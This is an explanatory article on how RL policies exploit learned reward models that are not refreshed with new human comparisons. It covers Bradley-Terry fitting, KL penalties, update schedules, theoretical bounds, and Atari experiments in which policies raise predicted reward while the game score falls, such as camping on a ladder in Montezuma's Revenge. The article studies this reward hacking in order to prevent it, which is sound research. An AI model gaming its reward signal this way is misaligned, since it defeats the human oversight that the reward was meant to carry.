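# How policies exploit a learned reward model that is not updated often enough, and how to prevent it

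## Learning a reward from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts to get more of it. In a computer game, the score can serve as the reward. A chatbot has no such number, so developers ask people to compare pieces of behaviour and fit a neural network, the reward model, to their choices. The reward model then supplies the reward. The system being trained is called the policy, a rule that turns a situation or a prompt into behaviour.

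RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it within post-training, the work that turns a model trained on internet text into a usable assistant. Developers use RLHF for qualities that are hard to specify, such as tone, and other rewards where a program can check the answer.

A reward model is reliable, at best, on behaviour similar to what people compared. If a policy trains on the model's scores for long enough without new comparisons, it can learn behaviour that scores highly but that people do not want. This is called exploitation. The score rises because of the reward model's errors, while the true reward, which is how well the behaviour matches what people want, stalls or falls.

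### Why learn a reward at all

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which scaled the method up to modern neural networks, gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. A programmer would have to write the reward as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function will often reward behaviour that isn't what people wanted. For some tasks people can demonstrate the behaviour instead, but they cannot easily demonstrate how to move a body that has many joints and is nothing like their own. They can usually still tell which of two attempts looks better. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda from DeepMind, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They acknowledge that this assumption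 fails in some cases, such as yes-or-no questions.

A person could in principle give the reward directly, without a reward model, but would have to judge all of the policy's practice, which may take hundreds or thousands of hours. In the Atari video-game experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the policy trained for 50 million time steps, while human raters compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips. Those clips cover at most 275,000 steps, a little over half of one per cent of the total, and for the rest of its training the policy learned from reward model scores that nobody checked.

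### The training loop

The policy acts, a person compares pairs of its behaviours, the reward model learns to predict the person's choices, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores. These steps should then repeat.

In a shooting game, the system cuts two 1.7-second clips from the policy's play. The left clip shows the policy's ship shooting an enemy ship, and the right clip shows an enemy shooting the policy's ship. This example comes from the instructions that Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors, who had to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and typically needed three to five seconds. They could also declare a tie or click "can't tell". Here the contractor picks the left clip. The reward model scores each moment of play, and a clip's score is the sum of these scores, so fitting the model to this choice raises the left clip's score relative to the right's.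 The policy keeps playing, with the model's score as its reward at every step, and actions that lead to hits on enemy ships become more frequent.

Training on chatbot replies follows much the same steps. Lambert gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply tells the user to practise the slides, sleep and stop overthinking it. The other opens with sympathy and suggests one quick practice run before resting. Suppose a labeller prefers the second. Here the reward model gives a single score based on the prompt and the whole reply, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more probable. The label records the labeller's choice but not the reason for it, which could be the second reply's warmth or its greater length.

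Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built OpenAI's InstructGPT models with this loop. They first trained the policy to imitate answers written by people, then trained it against a reward model. To save labelling time, they had each labeller rank four to nine replies to a prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. Their labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a reward model has to learn from some conflicting labels.

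### From comparisons to scores

The usual way to cope is to predict a probability and not a winner. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, does this. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two behaviours. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. If the two scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If A scores 1 point higher, it predicts that people choose A 73% of the time, and if A scores 3 points higher, 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, estimating the chance that one player beats another from the difference in their ratings.

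Fitting the reward model means adjusting its weights to make the cross-entropy loss small. For one comparison the loss is

loss = −log P(the choice the person made)

and the total adds this up over all comparisons. Suppose the reward model puts the left game clip ahead by 1. If the contractor picks the left clip, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the contractor picks the right clip, it is −log 0.27, about 1.31. The push on the score gap also differs: it is proportional to the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the person did not make, so 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Surprising labels move the network a lot, and confident correct predictions hardly move it.

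One careless click on an obvious pair produces a large loss, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. The predicted probability that the rater picks the option with the higher reward then cannot exceed 95%, and it is about 71% when the rewards differ by 1.

Comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so a single score means nothing by itself. Developers therefore choose a zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0, and Christiano and colleagues both shifted their rewards and rescaled them to a constant spread. Developers who refit a reward model during training have to repeat this each time. Otherwise, a jump in the policy's score may reflect only a new zero point.

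### The KL penalty

Policies that train on a reward model usually train on its score minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy, most often the policy from which training started. The measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the current policy gives to reply y on prompt x, and ρ(y|x) the probability under the reference policy. The KL divergence of π from ρ is the average of

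log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

over replies that the current policy writes. It is zero when the two policies give identical probabilities, and it grows fastest when the current policy favours replies that the reference policy would almost never produce. People often speak of it as a distance, though strictly it is not one, since swapping the two policies changes the value.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the method to text, trained on the reward

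R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If a reply has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference policy, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the reply loses 0.23 from its score. One purpose of the term, according to Ziegler and colleagues, is to stop the policy from moving too far from the range in which the reward model is valid. Another is to keep the text coherent and on topic. By Lambert's account most RLHF implementations still used such a penalty in 2026.

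KL divergence is still a crude measure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out that changes unrelated to the reward can greatly increase a policy's KL divergence, while a small, well-targeted change can substantially alter its behaviour with little increase in KL.

### Update schedules and lag

The loop does not specify how often to collect new comparisons from people. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines the three main schedules.

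- **Offline updating**: the starting policy generates all the behaviour that people compare. Developers fit the reward model once, and the policy then trains on it to the end. The reward model is frozen for the whole of policy training.
- **Periodic updating**: training proceeds in rounds. In each round the latest policy generates new pairs, and developers refit the reward model on everything collected so far before training the policy again. Asghari and colleagues used rounds of 400 batches with 64 comparisons in each, so 25,600 new comparisons per round. They restarted both networks from their initial weights every time.
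- **Online updating**: the two models change together in small steps. After each batch of 64 comparisons Asghari and colleagues adjusted the reward model a little, then the policy a little, and let the new policy generate the next batch.

Papers use the word "online" differently. Ziegler and colleagues described their data collection as online, but they refitted the reward model 19 times at intervals after the first fit, which is periodic updating as defined above. Christiano and colleagues' system was online in the full sense, with acting, labelling and fitting all running at once.

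The update schedule controls lag, which is how far the current policy's behaviour has moved from the behaviour the reward model was last fitted on. Lag is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was fitted on and the data it is now used on. It depends on how much the policy's behaviour changes rather than how long the policy trains, so a policy with a high learning rate can create more lag in an hour than a barely changing policy does in a week. Under offline updating, lag tends to grow throughout the run. Under periodic updating, it grows within each round and drops at the refit, provided the new comparisons come from the current policy. The KL divergence from the starting policy tracks lag only until the first refit. After that, a policy can be far from where it started and have hardly any lag, because the reward model has been fitted on newer behaviour.

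Engineers use "stale" for lag and for two other problems. The first is that people's preferences change. Users who once liked long, sympathetic replies may tire of them, and last year's reward model is then out of date even if the policy has not changed. Collecting new labels on the old replies would fix this, but it would do little about lag, where people's preferences are the same but the policy behaves in new ways.

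The second concerns the samples the policy trains on. Reinforcement learning algorithms often take several update steps on one batch of replies, so by the last step the batch comes from a slightly older version of the policy. The standard correction weights each sample by the ratio of its probability under the new version to its probability under the old one, within limits. Lambert describes it in detail. This corrects the policy's update but doesn't fix errors in the reward model's scores.

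### Simulating the human judge

To study exploitation, researchers need to know the true reward at many points in training, and asking people each time is expensive. In games, researchers can use the built-in score instead, as long as the policy never receives it. For text, Gao and colleagues replaced the human with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels and kept the rest for testing. They then trained a policy on a small model's score and could score its replies with the gold model at any point. This let them measure overoptimisation, the stage of training at which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward falls.

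The gold model is deliberately much larger than the reward models trained to imitate it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for a network of finite size to capture, and the difference in size reproduces that limitation. Gao and colleagues always marked the reply with the higher gold score as the winner. Asghari and colleagues, whose judge derives from the large language model Gemini 1.5 Pro, drew the winner at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, which is closer to the inconsistency of real labellers.

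The main weakness is that the gold model, which stands in for human judgment, is itself a reward model. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models correlate substantially with one another, so the results may not carry over to people. If the small model and the gold model make the same mistake, a policy that exploits it raises both scores and appears to have improved. The method also treats the gold labels as correct by definition. Real labellers sometimes pick a reply that only appears to be what they want, and this kind of experiment cannot detect the resulting damage.

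### The first clear statements of the problem

Christiano and colleagues observed the failure in 2017. To test their design, they collected all their comparisons at the start of training, and the resulting policies behaved bizarrely. They concluded that "human feedback needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

A year later, Leike and colleagues made the general point in a research agenda that "the agent learns to exploit reward models that are frozen". Without further feedback, they argued, nobody can correct the loopholes that the policy finds. They proposed online feedback, in which the reward model trains in parallel with the policy. The reward model can then adapt to the situations the policy now visits, and users can spot attempts to game the reward and label them accordingly. Leike and colleagues called their supporting experiments preliminary and expected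 online feedback to mitigate only some of the problems of distribution shift. They also worried that supplying the right feedback at the right moment could be prohibitively expensive unless the system helped determine when it needed feedback.

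## Why a policy exploits a reward model that lags behind it

When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, the policy behaved bizarrely. They explained that the situations a policy reaches change as it learns, so a reward model fitted beforehand captures only part of the true reward. A policy that maximises this part can behave in ways nobody wants. Later work has mostly added detail to this explanation.

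A reward model is trained on replies that people compared, and those comparisons don't directly constrain its scores for replies unlike them. It scores unfamiliar replies using whatever patterns it picked up in training, some of which are accidental. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. If the starting policy apologises only when it has reason to, such a pattern barely reduces the reward model's accuracy on its training data.

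Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more probable, whatever the reason for the score. The score is the true reward plus an error, and the policy's updates depend only on the sum. A reply that people would love and a reply that the reward model badly overrates can therefore gain probability at the same rate. This can happen even if the policy has no representation of the reward model or of what people want. For example, apologies score well, so the policy apologises more often, even when there is nothing to apologise for.

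By now the policy writes replies that were rare or absent in the comparisons, so the reward model has to extrapolate. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls this kind of error decision-dependent, because optimising the reward model's scores changes which replies it has to score next. The policy moves towards replies with high scores, and far from the comparison data a high score is more likely to be an error.

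With a frozen reward model, the policy produces exactly the replies that would expose the error, and nobody compares them.

Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons gives little warning of exploitation, because they come from the same old behaviour as the training data. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, point out that the error that matters is on the replies optimisation selects, and that it can be large even when the average error on old replies is tiny. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines the generalisation gap as how much worse the reward model predicts preferences on the optimised policy's replies than on those in its training data.

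### A straight line fitted to a curve

An example with a single number shows the whole mechanism. Let the policy's behaviour be a number a, say the amount of detail in a reply, and let the true reward be

r(a) = 4a − a²

More detail helps up to a = 2, where the reward peaks at 4, and hurts after that. The starting policy's behaviour varies evenly between 0 and 1, so all the data lie there. The reward model can only be a straight line, and the least-squares fit over that range is

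3a + 1/6

This fit uses the rewards themselves, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Comparisons would determine only the slope, but the policy uses nothing else.

On its own data, the line's error never exceeds 1/6. It ranks every pair of behaviours between 0 and 1 correctly, so it would get every held-out comparison in that range right. The policy then trains with the line as its reward, starting from 0.5.

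| Behaviour a | Line's score | True reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.75 | −0.08 |
| 1 | 3.17 | 3.00 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 6.17 | 4.00 | 2.17 |
| 3 | 9.17 | 3.00 | 6.17 |
| 4.5 | 13.67 | −2.25 | 15.92 |

When the policy first leaves the data, the true reward keeps rising. Between 1 and 2, the line overrates the behaviour by up to 2.17 but still slopes in the right direction. Past 2, the true reward falls while the line keeps rising. The line ranks a pair correctly only if the two values add up to less than 4, so once all of the policy's behaviour lies above 2, the line ranks every pair backwards. A developer who watched only the line's score would see it rise by 3 points per unit throughout.

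Suppose that developers instead refit the line from time to time, each time on fresh data from an interval one unit wide around the policy's current position c. The slope of the new line is

4 − 2c

which is 3 at 0.5, 1 at 1.5, −1 at 2.5 and −5 at 4.5. New labels correct the old line quickly. At a = 4 and a = 5 the true rewards are 0 and −5, so under the Bradley-Terry model people pick 4 more than 99% of the time. The old line puts 5 ahead by 3 points, a 95% prediction in the wrong direction. Almost every such label is a surprise and pulls hard on the line.

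How well refitting works depends on how far the policy moves between refits. If it moves 1 unit in the direction of the slope each time, it goes from 0.5 to 1.5 and then alternates between 2.5 and 1.5. The true reward is 3.75 at both, close to the best possible. If it moves 3 units, it alternates between 0.5 and 3.5, where the true reward is 1.75, so it is no better off at any refit than it was at the start. If it moves 4 units, it alternates between 0.5 and 4.5, where the true rewards are 1.75 and −2.25. Each refitted reward model is accurate at the policy's current position but badly wrong at the position the policy reaches by the next refit.

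A policy that moves s units between refits ends up at most s units from the peak. The loss of true reward is the square of that distance, so it is at most s², and halving the movement cuts the worst-case loss to a quarter. This bound depends on how far the policy moves and not on how long it takes, which is why lag is measured in movement rather than hours.

Real training usually moves a policy faster where the slope is steeper. If the policy moves m times the slope between refits, its signed distance from the peak is multiplied by 1 − 2m each time. The policy converges if m is below 1, swings back and forth by the same amount if m equals 1, and swings wider each time if m is above 1. A higher learning rate or more training steps between refits will raise m, so refitting too rarely can move the policy further from the peak as well as stall its progress.

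### When the reward model is too simple

The line fails because no straight line matches the curve everywhere. Ten million more measurements between 0 and 1 would only make the estimated slope of 3 more precise. A model is misspecified if its family of functions does not contain the true function. Covariate shift occurs when the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF combines misspecification and covariate shift.

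Their argument compares two reward models. Let L₁(θ) be the expected cross-entropy loss of a reward model with weights θ on pairs of replies from the starting policy, and Lᵢ(θ) the same loss on pairs from the policy at training step i. Developers fit the reward model on the starting policy's replies, so with unlimited data they would find the weights θ° that minimise L₁. At step i, however, the policy needs a reward model that is accurate on its current replies, with the weights θ* that minimise Lᵢ. By the definition of a minimum,

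Lᵢ(θ°) ≥ Lᵢ(θ*)

The two sides are equal if the current policy is still the starting policy, which typically holds only for the first update. After that, the fitted weights are an inconsistent estimate of θ*, meaning they do not approach it however many old comparisons the developers add. The direction of each policy update depends on these weights, so it is generally wrong too. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and training.

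They support this with a bound on the error from having only n comparisons. One term of the bound is proportional to 1/√n, so four times as many comparisons halves it. The other depends on how flexible the network is, and for ordinary networks with bounded weights it also goes to zero as n grows. But the bound covers only the loss on the starting policy's replies.

The argument depends most on the network being unable to represent the true human reward exactly. If it could, the same weights would minimise the loss on every policy's replies, and the inequality would become an equality at every step. The argument also requires that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that people's judgement of a given pair does not change, and that the prompts keep coming from the same source, so that only the replies change.

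A network with billions of weights is much less limited than a straight line, and the inequality does not give the size of the gap, which could be too small to matter. Still, the inequality shows that more data from the old policy cannot be relied on as a general cure. Refitting also has limits, because θ* is only the best fit to the current replies, just as the line refitted at 4.5 is wrong at 0.5. Ackermann and colleagues, who propose reweighting the old comparisons to correct for the shift, acknowledge that removing it does not guarantee the best policy.

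Some misspecification is harmless. A reward model may fail to capture that people rate more generously on some prompts than on others, but if this adds the same amount to every reply on a prompt, it cancels when two of those replies are compared. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for numerical ratings in *Pointwise or Pairwise*. When they fit a model to single ratings, their error bound includes a term for the misfit that more data cannot remove. When they fit it to differences between ratings on the same prompt, the term disappears. They assume that the model can represent everything that distinguishes one reply from another. The straight line violates this assumption because it gets the differences between behaviours wrong.

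### When the highest score picks out the largest error

Even a reward model with no such limits learns from a finite number of noisy labels, so it will overrate some replies and underrate others by chance. These errors can still do harm even if they average zero over all replies, because training pushes the policy toward the overrated ones.

If 10 replies are equally good and the score of each is off by an independent random error from the standard normal distribution, the highest-scoring reply is overrated by about 1.5 on average. With 100 replies it is overrated by about 2.5, and with 1,000 by about 3.2. Picking the top reply looks like a large improvement when judged by score, even though the replies are equally good. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who overestimated the prize the most. Reinforcement learning selects for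 errors in the same way when it raises the probability of high-scoring replies, although it does not pick them from a list.

Random error of this sort does not explain why the true reward would fall, because replies usually differ in quality as well. Suppose true quality and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 1,000 replies then scores about 4.6 above average, and half of that is true quality. If the errors are twice as large as the differences in quality, the best-scoring reply scores about 7.2 above average, of which 1.4 is true quality. Most of the apparent gain is error, but the reply is still better than one picked at random. For the true reward to fall, the errors must be more extreme, or larger on the replies that optimisation favours.

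Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy, while their true reward is no higher than before. Errors are heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly than exponentially as they get larger, and light-tailed otherwise. For example, suppose that under the starting policy the chance of a score above t is 1/t². A policy that writes a reply scoring above one million once in 100,000 replies adds at least 10 points to its average score, at a KL divergence of only about 0.00015. If scores were instead normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and so light-tailed, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.02.

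When errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the KL penalty instead makes the optimal policy's true reward grow without limit, provided that the true reward has no upper limit. To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues used an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts from a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails, so policies probably don't exploit such reward models through heavy-tailed errors. But Kwa and colleagues also expect that errors are not independent of the true reward in practice, in which case their light-tail result no longer applies. For example, a reward model that overrates long replies makes errors that grow with length, which the policy can easily increase.

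Chance errors are largest where there are few comparisons. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, analyse a choice between three options in which the data cover a good option well and a poor one hardly at all. Suppose the poor option appears in only one comparison, against an option whose true reward is 1 higher. A labeller following the Bradley-Terry model has a 27% chance of picking the poor option. If this happens, the loss on that comparison keeps falling as the poor option's score rises, and there is no other label to lower the score.

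Rashidinejad and Tian prove that several methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, can fail in this way. When true rewards range from 0 to 1, the resulting policy has at least about a 10% chance of falling more than 0.15 short of the best available one. Keeping the policy close to its starting point does not prevent this. The reverse can also happen, where a good option loses its only comparison by chance and training drives a good starting policy away from that option. The comparisons in their setting can come from any source, so lag itself does not cause the failure. But a policy that has moved to where comparisons are scarce faces the same problem, and a frozen reward model gets no further labels that could correct a misleading one.

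### Low training error and high regret

According to Ackermann and colleagues, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) proves that under distribution shift, a reward model with a small training error can lead to a policy with a large regret. Regret is the amount of true reward by which a policy falls short of the best policy, or of some good policy chosen for comparison.

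For example, suppose that the starting policy writes a certain reply once in 10,000 times, and that the reward model overrates this reply by 1 point but scores all others correctly. Over the starting policy's replies, the mean squared error is 0.0001, so the root mean squared error is 0.01. Once the policy has learned to write this reply every time, the reward model overrates it by 1 point, which is 100 times the original root mean squared error.

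Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give general limits. Let ρ be the starting policy, π another policy and ε² the mean squared error of the reward model over replies from ρ. Define the coverage number C as the average of

π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)

over replies that π writes. It is the formula for KL divergence without the logarithm, and it equals 1 when the policies are identical. The average size of the reward model's error on the replies of π is then at most √C × ε. In the example, C is 10,000 and √C is 100, so the error reaches the limit exactly. The KL divergence is only 9.2, because the logarithm flattens the enormous increase in one reply's probability. A modest KL divergence can therefore go with a very large increase in error.

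Huang and colleagues also prove that careful optimisation cannot always avoid the damage. They consider any method that can sample from the starting policy and look up scores, but never sees the true reward. For any C of 16 or more that the starting policy allows, there is some true reward, and some reward model with error ε², for which the method falls short of a policy with a coverage number of at most C by at least

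¼ × √(C × ε²)

With the numbers above, this is a quarter of a point. It is a worst case over all possible errors, so it does not predict how a typical reward model behaves. But it means that a low average error on the starting policy's replies is no guarantee by itself.

The same analysis covers best-of-N sampling, which draws N replies from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest score. No reply can become more than N times as probable this way, so the average error is at most √N × ε. A larger N makes the candidates more likely to include a good reply, but also more likely to include a badly overrated one. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the regret grows in proportion to √N, up to logarithmic factors. In the earlier example with normal errors, more candidates always helped because every reply had errors of the same typical size. Here, the large errors occur on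 rare replies, which a small sample seldom contains.

### When lag does no harm

The √C limit also shows when a developer can safely keep using an old reward model. If no reply has become more than twice as probable as it was under the policy that generated the comparisons, C is at most 2 and the average error is at most 1.4 times ε, however long the policy has trained.

A policy can also move far from the reward model's training data without harm if the reward model extrapolates correctly. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) studies the case in which the model can represent the true function. For a large class of such problems, an ordinary fit to the old data predicts the new data as well as any method can, up to a constant factor, and reweighting the old data can't improve on it by more than that factor. If the reward model in the example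 could be any quadratic curve instead of a line, fitting it to exact measurements between 0 and 1 would recover 4a − a² exactly, and the policy could finish training without a refit.

Noise makes this much harder. The paper's bound on the prediction error is proportional to a mismatch factor divided by the number of data points. The factor measures how poorly the old data determine predictions on the new data. For a quadratic fitted to noisy measurements spread evenly over 0 to 1, it is 3 for predictions within that range and about 45,800 for a prediction at 4.5. With 100 measurements and noise of standard deviation 0.1, the typical error is about 0.02 inside the range and 2.1 at 4.5. Unlike with the straight line, more old data would help, but matching the accuracy inside the range would take about 15,000 times as many measurements.

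Developers can hardly tell from the old comparisons which situation they are in, because the straight line and the true curve rank every pair between 0 and 1 the same way. Their rankings differ only outside that range, where the starting policy produced no outputs.

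## Experiments with frozen reward models in games and simulated robots

The clearest experiments on exploitation come from video games and physics simulators, where researchers can compare the reward model's score with the real one throughout training. Most use synthetic labels, which a program produces by comparing two clips of play and choosing the one that earned more points. These labels always match the game score unless the researchers add errors, so if a policy's predicted reward rises while its game score falls, human error can't explain it.

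### Labels collected only at the start

The 2017 test by Christiano and colleagues was an ablation, which removes one part of a system to see what that part contributes. Their full system collected 25% of its comparisons from an untrained policy on the simulated robots, and 500 out of 5,500 in Atari. It collected the rest as the policy learned, at a rate that fell over time. The falling rate was a compromise between making the reward model good early on and letting it adapt to situations that the policy reached later. The ablated version collected all its comparisons at the beginning. The robot experiments used 700 synthetic labels and five runs per task. The Atari experiments used 5,500 labels and three runs per game, except that the ablated version had only 5,000 labels.

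In the simulated robot experiments, the full system nearly matched policies trained on the true reward in all eight tasks when its 700 labels were spread over training. Policies did poorly when the labels were bunched at the start, so a shortage of labels doesn't explain the poor results. Christiano and colleagues published these results only as learning curves averaged over three to five runs, which are too few to tell which tasks suffered most.

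"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes one failure in Pong, where a player wins a point by getting the ball past the opponent and loses one by missing it. Some of the policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the same volley could repeat endlessly. Such a policy scores about 0, compared with about −21 for an untrained player, which loses nearly every point, and about 20 for policies trained with continuing labels. The true reward therefore rose a great deal and then stalled rather than falling.

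The failure fits Christiano and colleagues' explanation that a reward model fitted beforehand captures only part of the true reward. Clips of an untrained Pong player presumably show many missed balls and hardly any points won, so a reward model can learn from them that missing is bad without learning that scoring is good. In *learning from human preferences*, an open-source reproduction of the system, the reward model also seemed to give a small positive reward whenever the policy hit the ball, even though the synthetic labels counted only points. This may have contributed to the failure, because if the reward model in the ablation did the same, the policy would have earned reward for every hit in an endless volley. But the reproduction's policy still learned to play Pong with labels collected throughout training, so rewarding hits isn't enough on its own to cause the failure.

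The ablation changed two things at once. Labels on untrained play are out of date by the time the policy has improved, and they cover a narrow range of mostly bad behaviour. A fixed set of comparisons that included skilled play might have done better. The experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from lag and how much from poor data.

However, a varied data set would not necessarily be enough. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) fitted reward models to fixed sets of comparisons. The models predicted held-out comparisons about as well as the training comparisons, but policies trained on these models did far worse on the true reward than policies trained on it directly. Missing information was not the cause, because the reward models could observe every feature that the preferences depended on. The high test accuracy also rules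 out ordinary overfitting.

### New policies trained on a finished reward model

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, froze reward models that had already trained a good policy. They used nine Atari games. In the main version of their method, the policy first imitated three to nine episodes of expert play, then trained for 50 million steps in 500 rounds of 100,000. The reward model stayed fixed within each round. After each round, a program labelled some new pairs of clips, and the reward model trained on all the data collected so far. Ibarz and colleagues call this online training, but in this report's terms it is periodic updating with very short rounds.

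The full schedule had 6,800 labels, of which 500 came before the first round. The rest arrived at a falling rate, from about 50 per round early on to about 5 per round at the end. This was enough to produce strong policies in some games. In Private Eye, policies trained with the full schedule and some extra labels made automatically from the demonstrations averaged about 52,000 points, compared with 42,500 for the same algorithm trained on the game score.

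Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the best run in each game, froze it, and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The new policies did not do significantly better in any game than those trained alongside their reward model, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. These results are surprising because the frozen reward model was fully trained from the first step and did not change while the new policy learned.

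For these three games, Ibarz and colleagues plotted the predicted reward and the game score during training. The predicted reward rises sharply while the game score plummets. The policy learned very well by the only measure it received. If it had failed to learn, both curves would have stayed low. A developer without access to the game score would have thought the run was successful. Each plot shows a single run. Leike and colleagues reprinted one of the plots in their research agenda as an example of a policy gaming its reward model.

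Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe what two of these policies did. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to cross a ladder to reach a key, one policy went to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, the other paced left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and occasionally jumped towards the suspect and missed.

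### Why the policy stayed on the ladder

Each label covers a whole clip of 25 steps. When a clip in which the player takes the key beats one in which nothing happens, the label doesn't show which step earned the points. The reward model can split the credit between the key and the top of the ladder and still predict the label correctly, as long as every trip up the ladder ends with the key. The new policy collected the reward for the ladder over and over without taking the key.

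Ibarz and colleagues found signs of this when they compared the learned reward with the true one over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. With synthetic labels, the two generally agreed well, though less closely over the shorter stretches. They conclude that this looser short-term agreement makes a reward model exploitable in games where a policy can take advantage of badly timed rewards. The comparison used play from a successful policy, which does not linger on ladders, so it could not guarantee that the rewards would also agree on a new policy's play.

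Marklund and colleagues offer a more general explanation. They distinguish the reward of a situation from its value, which is the reward expected to follow from it. Being near the key has value but earns no reward. People often choose between clips partly by what they expect to happen next, so a reward model trained as if their choices reflected only immediate reward will learn a mixture of reward and value.

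Their main example has three states. With names borrowed from the game, the floor gives a reward of 0, the ladder −1 and the key 20. Suppose that an attempt to leave the floor succeeds 1% of the time, that the ladder leads to the key, and that taking the key puts the player back on the floor. Now let the learned reward be correct everywhere except on the ladder, where it is 1 instead of −1. The averages per step over a long run are then:

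| Policy | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the floor | 0 | 0 |
| Stay on the ladder | 1 | −1 |
| Take the key every time | 0.21 | 0.19 |

A policy that maximises the learned reward stays on the ladder, which is the worst it can do. An error of 2 points in one state is enough to cause this, because the player can rarely reach the valuable key but can always stay on the ladder. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, leads to this worst policy if the key is valuable enough and leaving the floor is hard enough. They expect similar problems wherever the real goal is hard to revisit and a step on the way to it is easy to repeat.

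The account fits Montezuma's Revenge, but the synthetic labeller counted only the points earned inside a clip and ignored what might happen afterwards, so the misplaced reward more likely came from the ambiguity within clips. The source of the error affects whether new labels help. A synthetic labeller would rate a clip of a player sitting on the ladder no higher than any other clip without points, so new comparisons would correct the error. But a person who likes to see the player close to the key might keep rewarding it. Marklund and colleagues treat the missed jumps in Private Eye as a separate problem, in which the reward model seems to have rewarded nearly catching the suspect.

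The amount of information in the labels probably matters too. Points are rare in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so in many pairs neither clip contains any, and the program labels the pair a tie, which gives little information about which actions lead towards points. Freezing the reward model did the most damage in these two games and Hero, all three of which Ibarz and colleagues had picked because they are hard to explore.

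### Drops in the score with continuing labels

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the labels stopped. With continuing labels, the game score sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, but the drop was temporary. Labellers are unlikely to see an exploit until the policy uses it often. Near the end of training, they compare 5 pairs of clips per round, and these 10 clips are chosen at random from 100,000 steps of play. An exploit that takes up 1% of the play would appear in about one clip every ten rounds. Once it takes up half of the play, it would appear in about five clips per round, which soon provides enough labels to correct the reward model, though the policy loses score in the meantime.

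Noisy labels made these drops more common. In the runs with human labellers, between 5% and 10% of the labels were wrong, which did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. People also labelled clips only about every six hours, or every twelve rounds, so the policy had longer to develop an exploit before anyone saw it. Ibarz and colleagues also report that labellers tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the policy headed in a particular direction. This created "reward pits" that trapped the policy in repetitive, fruitless behaviour even though labelling continued. The finding that exploitation persisted only with frozen feedback is therefore strongest for synthetic labels.

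### Two different kinds of frozen reward model

The frozen reward models in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues and of Ibarz and colleagues had very different gaps in their training data, though papers often cite the experiments together as evidence against freezing reward models. The reward model in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 ablation was trained only on the play of an untrained policy. The policy's behavior resembled that data at first but moved away from it as the policy improved, so the reward model fell further behind as training went on.

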